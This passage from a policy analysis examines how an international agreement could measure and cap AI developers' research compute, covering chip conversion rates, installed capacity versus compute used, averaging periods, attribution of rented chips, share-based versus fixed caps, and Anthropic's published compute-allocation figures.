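NERSC also converted researchers' past usage by dividing it by 6 instead of 6.5. Verdier explains that this allowed for different usage across the four machines, and that NERSC had not finished calculating the rate for Franklin's new quad-core processors when the request forms opened. A project with 65,000 POWER3 hours would have seen 10,833 XT4 hours on its form instead of 10,000. That 8% difference does little harm on a request form, but a regulator that converted a research cap the same way would raise every developer's allowance by the same percentage.

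NERSC has changed its reference machine more than once since then. Its *How usage is charged* describes rates based on typical performance relative to a machine called Hopper, and its *Queues and Charges* uses nodes of the newer Perlmutter.

Some scores have no fixed reference. HPC Challenge, a set of supercomputer benchmarks, publishes an average scaled against the other results in its database, so a machine's score changes as faster machines are added. If a cap used such a score, a developer's declared total could fall because someone else had built a faster computer.

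The simplest solution is to keep the H100-equivalent as the unit even after the H100 is obsolete. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement makes this possible by defining the unit as a fixed number of operations per second. For a benchmark-based unit, a regulator could test each new reference chip against the previous one and multiply the resulting ratios. Errors can build up with each comparison. If four successive comparisons were each 5% too high, the final rate would be 22% too high. Keeping some older chips in working order would let the regulator check the final rate directly.

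Revised rates should take effect on a fixed date announced in advance, as the grid's new benchmark did. Otherwise, a developer that planned its year around the old rates could suddenly exceed the cap.

### When algorithms improve

Better algorithms let a developer do more research with the same chips. That may be a reason to lower the cap on how much computing a developer may use, but it doesn't change the conversion rate between an H100 and a GB300, which compares how much computing each chip supplies.

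Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They write that the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same control over capability. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, when a single H100 would exceed it. Progress can also be sudden. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself.

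Lowering the cap or the percentage accounts for this more clearly than tripling every chip's conversion rate each year, and it works for both kinds of limit. If the rates tripled, a developer with 90,000 H100-equivalents would declare 270,000 the next year with the same hardware, and an inspector would have to undo the adjustment to compare the figure with a count of chips. Tripling the rates would also have no effect under a percentage limit, because research compute and total compute would triple together.

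The threefold trend describes training, so it is a weak basis for automatically tightening a research-inference budget. Testing what models can do would be more informative. The draft agreement's technical body can require tests of newly trained models to help decide whether the thresholds need revising. Scher and colleagues also want the body to watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable, since these would increase the research a developer could do without any training.

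The draft lets this technical body change definitions and thresholds, subject to a veto by any member of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If delay poses a security risk, the body's director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. An urgent change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus. The draft also schedules a review conference every three years. At the estimated pace of progress, training requirements would fall 27-fold between conferences, so the power to change thresholds sooner is essential.

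This urgent power does not expressly cover the definition of an H100-equivalent. If a new chip proved far more useful than its TPP implied, the director-general could lower the cluster threshold at once, but that would affect the owners of every type of chip. Correcting the conversion rate for that chip alone would require the ordinary procedure, where either government could block the change to protect its own chipmakers.

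An agreement on research budgets should therefore extend the urgent power to conversion rates and set a default rate for new chips. Under an absolute cap, the default for an untested chip could be its ratio to the H100 in arithmetic speed or in memory bandwidth, whichever is higher, which would give its owner a reason to have it tested quickly. Under a percentage limit, the default should apply only to chips used for research, because overcounting the chips that serve customers would loosen the limit.

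## Installed capacity or compute actually used

Once every type of chip has a conversion rate, a developer can express its whole fleet in one unit, but it still needs to know which chips and hours to count. A chip that sat idle all month should be included in a declaration of installed capacity but not in one of compute used.

### Capacity, reservations and use

Installed capacity is the combined rated speed of the chips a developer holds or controls, whether or not they are running. Reserved capacity is the part the developer has set aside for research. Compute used is the work the chips did over a period, measured in operations or accelerator-hours.

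The formula that Avellar and Grunewald propose for cloud companies links capacity to use:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Capacity is the peak rate of each accelerator times the number of accelerators. Multiplying capacity by utilization and active seconds gives the compute actually used. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that capacity is the relevant quantity for limiting how much a cloud company may offer a customer at any moment, and that operations are relevant to thresholds for training runs.

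Reserved capacity is the hardest of these quantities to determine, because a developer may not have a fixed research cluster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan (2026) adds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic plans this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In such a pool, chips can move between research and customers within hours, so a developer could only declare reserved capacity as an average over time.

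### One fleet in every unit

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, 50,000 GB300s and 50,000 Google TPU v7s (also called TPU7x). It assigns all the GB300s and 10,000 of the TPUs to research, or 30% of its chips. The table uses the earlier conversion rates and assumes a memory bandwidth of about 8 TB/s for the GB300 and 7.4 TB/s for the TPU.

| Unit | Whole fleet | Research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
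| Accelerators | 200,000 | 60,000 | 30% |
| Peak 16-bit rate (FLOP/s) | 3.39 × 10²⁰ | 1.48 × 10²⁰ | 44% |
| H100-equivalents, at 8 or 16 bits | 342,000 | 149,000 | 44% |
| Highest TPP | 6.42 billion | 3.37 billion | 52% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.1 million | 474,000 | 43% |

The research share rises above 30% because research has the newest chips. If the developer gave research 60,000 H100s instead, the share would still be 30% by number of chips but only 18% by 16-bit capacity and 15% by TPP.

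The unit also changes how much research a developer can do under a cap. If research is limited to 5% of the fleet, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the developer could use 10,000 GB300s under a count of chips, 6,780 under 16-bit capacity and 5,350 under TPP. A developer that did its research on H100s could use the most chips under TPP, which would allow 20,300.

To declare the same allocation as use, the developer needs the other two terms of the formula. Assume that the research chips are active for 90% of a 30-day month at 10% of their 16-bit peak rate. The customer chips are active for 70% of the month, because demand falls at night, but reach 20% utilization because they handle requests in larger batches. (All four figures are illustrative.)

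Research: 1.48 × 10²⁰ × 0.10 × 2.33 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Customers: 1.91 × 10²⁰ × 0.20 × 1.81 million seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Measure of use | Whole fleet | Research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated accelerator-hours | 144 million | 43.2 million | 30% |
| Active accelerator-hours | 109 million | 38.9 million | 36% |
| Operations at 16 bits | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
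| Operations, with the GB300s at 4 bits | 1.91 × 10²⁶ | 1.22 × 10²⁶ | 64% |

The last row assumes that memory bandwidth limits the GB300s, so they perform four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16. The customer chips stay at 16 bits. A plain count of operations then gives a research share of 64%, while bit-length weighting would leave it at 33%. If the customer chips also moved to 4 bits, the two shares would be closer.

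Even when the split of chips between customers and research stays the same, utilization affects the share as much as the number format does. The 16-bit share falls to 20% if the research chips run at 5% utilization and rises to 50% if they run at 20%.

A rule also has to use the same basis for research and for the total. If the developer divided the operations its research performed by the operations its whole fleet could have performed at peak, it would get:

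3.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.39 × 10²⁰ × 2.59 million seconds) ≈ 3.9%

A developer with 44% of its capacity in research would then comply with a 5% limit.

### What each basis is good for

Installed capacity is easier to inspect than actual use, and it indicates how quickly a developer or country could expand its research if it decided to break a limit.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this danger with a leading country and a follower six months behind, which agree to pause AI development but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute would have grown sixteenfold. A follower that started with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

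The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative calibration, but the mechanism is plausible without them. Throughout the pause, both countries could truthfully declare that they had used no compute for frontier development, whereas a declaration of capacity would have revealed the growing risk.

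The main objection to capacity is that it counts chips that developers aren't using. Developers can't easily avoid having idle chips, because they order hardware long before they need it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Many of the company's purchase agreements can't be cancelled or require payment regardless of usage, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. A company in this position could comply overnight with a new limit on use by stopping jobs, but might need years to comply with a limit on capacity.

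Measuring use also shows what a developer did with its chips. Two developers with identical fleets have the same capacity even if one ran research agents continuously and the other left half its chips switched off. If a limit is meant to slow research, only the first developer undermined it.

A regulator could reduce the charge for idle chips by exempting those that an inspector had sealed or disconnected. The exemption should depend on how long the chips would take to restart. Chips that need weeks of work to reconnect add little to what a developer could do quickly, but a developer could restart switched-off chips the same day. A capacity rule would also have to cover spare chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite failure data suggesting that data centers replace about nine of every 2,000 high-end GPUs each year, or about 900 a year in a fleet of 200,000. An allowance of 1% for spares would more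 than cover that.

A limit on use has a further weakness when it is set as a share of the operations performed. If customer demand in the example fell by half while research stayed the same, research would rise from 33% to 50% of operations, which could put the developer over the limit. The developer could get back under it by cutting research or by letting customers use the idle chips for free. If the share were measured against installed capacity instead, falling demand would not change it.

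### Averaging periods and bursts

A limit on use needs a period over which the developer adds up its compute. A long period lets the developer save its allowance and spend it quickly. If research may use 5% of a fleet's accelerator-hours, the developer could put the entire fleet on research for the following times and do none for the rest of the period:

| Averaging period | Longest time the whole fleet could do research |
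|---|---|
| One day | 1.2 hours |
| One week | 8.4 hours |
| 30 days | 1.5 days |
| One quarter | 4.6 days |
| One year | 18 days |

At an illustrative utilization of 40%, the example fleet could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits in those 18 days, twice the training threshold in California's SB 53. It could perform the same number by using 5% of its chips all year. The limit on the total is equally strict in both cases, but the 18-day run could end before a regulator knew about it.

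Fixed calendar periods make this worse. A developer could use one year's allowance in the last 18 days of December and the next year's in the first 18 days of January, for a total of 36 days in a row. A rolling period prevents this because the limit applies to any 365 consecutive days.

Most research gains little from bursts. Gan assumes in both papers that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Under that assumption, 20 times the compute for a twentieth of the year would produce:

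√20 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.22

That is less than a quarter of the progress from spreading the same compute evenly, so a developer seeking the most progress from a yearly allowance would use it steadily. Bursts are still attractive for a single large training run, or for overtaking a rival before anyone can react.

Very short periods cause problems for honest developers. Suppose a team uses a tenth of the fleet for a two-week experiment and runs nothing else that month. It uses 4.7% of the month's accelerator-hours, which is within a 5% monthly limit, but 10% of the hours in each of the two weeks. A 5% weekly limit would force the team to run the experiment on half as many chips for twice as long, for the same total compute.

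A regulator could allow some variation by combining a long period with a daily ceiling. With a yearly limit of 5% and a daily ceiling of 15%, the developer could triple its usual rate for a large experiment but would need at least 122 days to use up its allowance. The ceiling would have to apply to research rather than to the whole fleet, so the developer would need daily records of which jobs were research.

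Reports also have to arrive soon enough to be useful. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each customer's compute twice a year. That is reasonable for export controls, but a burst of use in early January might not appear in a report until July. In Gan's example, an agreement stops being worthwhile once the time to respond to a secret advance falls below 6.9 months. A six-month wait for a report would use up most of that time. Daily totals, sent automatically and audited later, would suit an international limit better.

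### Who declares rented chips

AI developers rent many of their chips, so a rule based on ownership would miss much of their research compute. Daily Sabah lists Anthropic's computing costs as fees to cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, rented data center capacity, equipment leases and energy. Under an ownership rule, Amazon and Google would declare chips that Anthropic controls.

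It makes more sense to attribute capacity to whoever can decide what the chips do. If a developer reserves chips for a year, they count as its capacity for that year, even when they are idle. If it rents chips on demand and the cloud company can reassign them an hour later, they count only for the hours the developer holds them. Compute used would always be attributed to the developer that submitted the jobs.

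A declaration needs a period as well as a date, because a developer could otherwise end its rentals just before each declaration and start them again the day after. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for the first ten days of a 30-day month. A declaration of its capacity on the last day would omit them. Averaged over the month, they count as 6,667 H100s, and their use comes to 4.8 million allocated accelerator-hours.

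The owner should still list the chips and name the customer that controls them, so that a regulator can find chips that neither party has declared. But the owner shouldn't count them in its own total. If Google rented the 50,000 TPUs in the example to the developer and both companies counted them, Google's total would include about 116,000 H100-equivalents that it couldn't use. A 5% limit would then let Google use an extra 5,800 H100-equivalents for research.

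A developer could also spread its work among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold with each. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about such customers, as banks do to detect fraud. A regulator that received all the reports could identify such customers itself by adding up the compute of each developer and its subsidiaries.

Chips on order shouldn't count until they are installed, although regulators would want to know about them. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, according to Daily Sabah. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's new commitments total roughly $800 billion. Even on the lower figure, a declaration of current capacity would be a poor guide to the size of Anthropic's fleet in a few years.

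### Caps by rate, total and share

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on inference. If a regulator applied the same cap to research capacity, measured at 16 bits, the cap would allow about 101,000 H100s, 40,000 GB300s or 43,500 TPUs. If the developer instead had to measure capacity in each chip's fastest format and count every operation equally, the limit for GB300s would be 6,700.

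A cap stated only in FLOP/s is ambiguous because it could apply to the chips' capacity or to the operations they actually perform. The research chips in the example have a capacity of 1.48 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 48% above the cap, but they average only 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s over the month, which is 13% of the cap. The 30,000 agents in the earlier example use about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, including the processing of text they read. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would therefore allow about a million such agents if it applied to operations performed, but about 100,000 if it applied to capacity and the chips ran at 10% utilization.

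A total sets how much compute a developer can use over the whole period. Running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a year gives about 3.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a yearly total of that size permits the same amount of work as the rate. But a developer with a large fleet could use up the total much faster, and larger fleets make more intense bursts possible. Work that takes the whole fleet 18 days today would take just over a day if the fleet grew sixteenfold.

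A share grows along with the fleet. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the example fleet grew at that rate, a 5% share and a fixed cap that both started at 17,100 H100-equivalents would soon diverge:

| Months | Whole fleet (H100-equivalents) | Research under a 5% share | Fixed cap as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 342,000 | 17,100 | 5% |
| 6 | 685,000 | 34,200 | 2.5% |
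| 12 | 1.37 million | 68,500 | 1.25% |
| 24 | 5.48 million | 274,000 | 0.3% |

After 26 months, the 5% share would be as large as the entire original fleet. To keep research compute constant, a regulator would have to halve the share every six months.

The assumed growth rate is fairly high. Gan bases it partly on Anthropic, whose quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every six months. Gan notes that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers and that spending isn't the same as physical compute. If the fleet instead doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates for new capacity worldwide, the 5% share would match the original fleet after about 39 months.

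Compute growth also weakens the effect of cutting the share of compute spent on capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models a developer that would need 18 months at full speed to go from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses top human experts. Halving that share adds 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute did not grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer reaches each stage later, when it has more chips.

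However, a share lets a company add chips for its customers without a regulator having to revise the rule, and it adjusts to companies of different sizes. A fixed cap of 17,100 H100-equivalents would not constrain a developer with 15,000 in total, while a 5% share would leave that developer only 750 for research. But if the danger comes from the absolute amount of research, it makes little sense to allow a company 20 times as much because it has 20 times as many customers.

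Developers can also raise a share-based allowance by adding chips to the total. If the developer in the example bought 100,000 old A100s, rated at 312 TFLOP/s each, and used them to serve customers, a 5% limit on capacity would let it move about 620 more GB300s into research. This would be expensive, but a developer that needed chips for customers anyway would have some reason to choose the type with the highest official score for its price.

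When the limit covers use over a whole year, a developer won't know the total until the year ends. Suppose the developer expects its fleet to double every six months and plans research that would use 5% of the resulting total. If deliveries fail and the fleet doesn't grow, the same research will use 11% of the actual total. Quarterly periods would reduce this error, as would basing each period's allowance on the previous period's total.

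A regulator could also combine a share with a fixed ceiling. With a 5% share and a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents, the example developer's allowance would grow with its fleet for about nine months and then stay at the ceiling. Small developers would keep a proportional limit, and large ones couldn't grow their research indefinitely by serving more customers.

### What developers already record

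Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how a developer divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, presents compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking AI development, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the same result as between 6% and 12% of computing resources going to "safety monitoring". Mint's wording is probably closer to what Anthropic measured, because it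 specifies which compute each percentage refers to.

That difference matters for the AI Futures Project's safety minimum, which is a share of all the company's compute. Anthropic's spending suggests that research and internal use take 66% to 73% of its compute. If so, 6% of that portion is about 4% of its total compute. Safety research that Anthropic kept secret wouldn't count toward the minimum, so the qualifying share could be even lower.

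Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its figures conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on people. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for producing such figures. Gan adds that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run that started or ended that week could have changed the share considerably, so a regulator would want continuous records, or at least records for weeks the company couldn't choose.

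The percentages show how Anthropic divides its research compute, but not how much it has. The 12% comes closest to describing research inference, but readers can't compare it with a cap in FLOP or H100-equivalents without knowing how much compute it represents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data to monitor measurements like these. The evaluators might be able to confirm the totals even if the company never publishes them.

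The registration statement gives totals, but in dollars. Tom's Hardware compiled the following figures from it, including its own estimates for free access and for research:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
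| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. If free users count as customers, the 2026 figure could be as high as 34%. Either way, Anthropic's share would have to more than double to reach the AI Futures Project's figure of 70% for external customers.

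These shares can change quickly. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A limit based on one year's share could therefore be much looser or tighter than one based on the next year's.

Dollars are a poor measure of compute. Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it, so its total spending is closer to a measure of reserved capacity than of work done. Prices also differ between contracts, and a drop in rental prices would look like a drop in research. The figures also don't separate research inference from training or experiments.

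Outsiders couldn't convert the spending into H100-equivalents even if they knew the average price of each type of chip. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Tom's Hardware found no breakdown by chip type in the filing. Anthropic presumably has that breakdown in its contracts and its scheduler, and the scheduler would also have the hours for each type. Declaring allocated accelerator-hours would therefore require little new measurement, apart from labelling which jobs were research.
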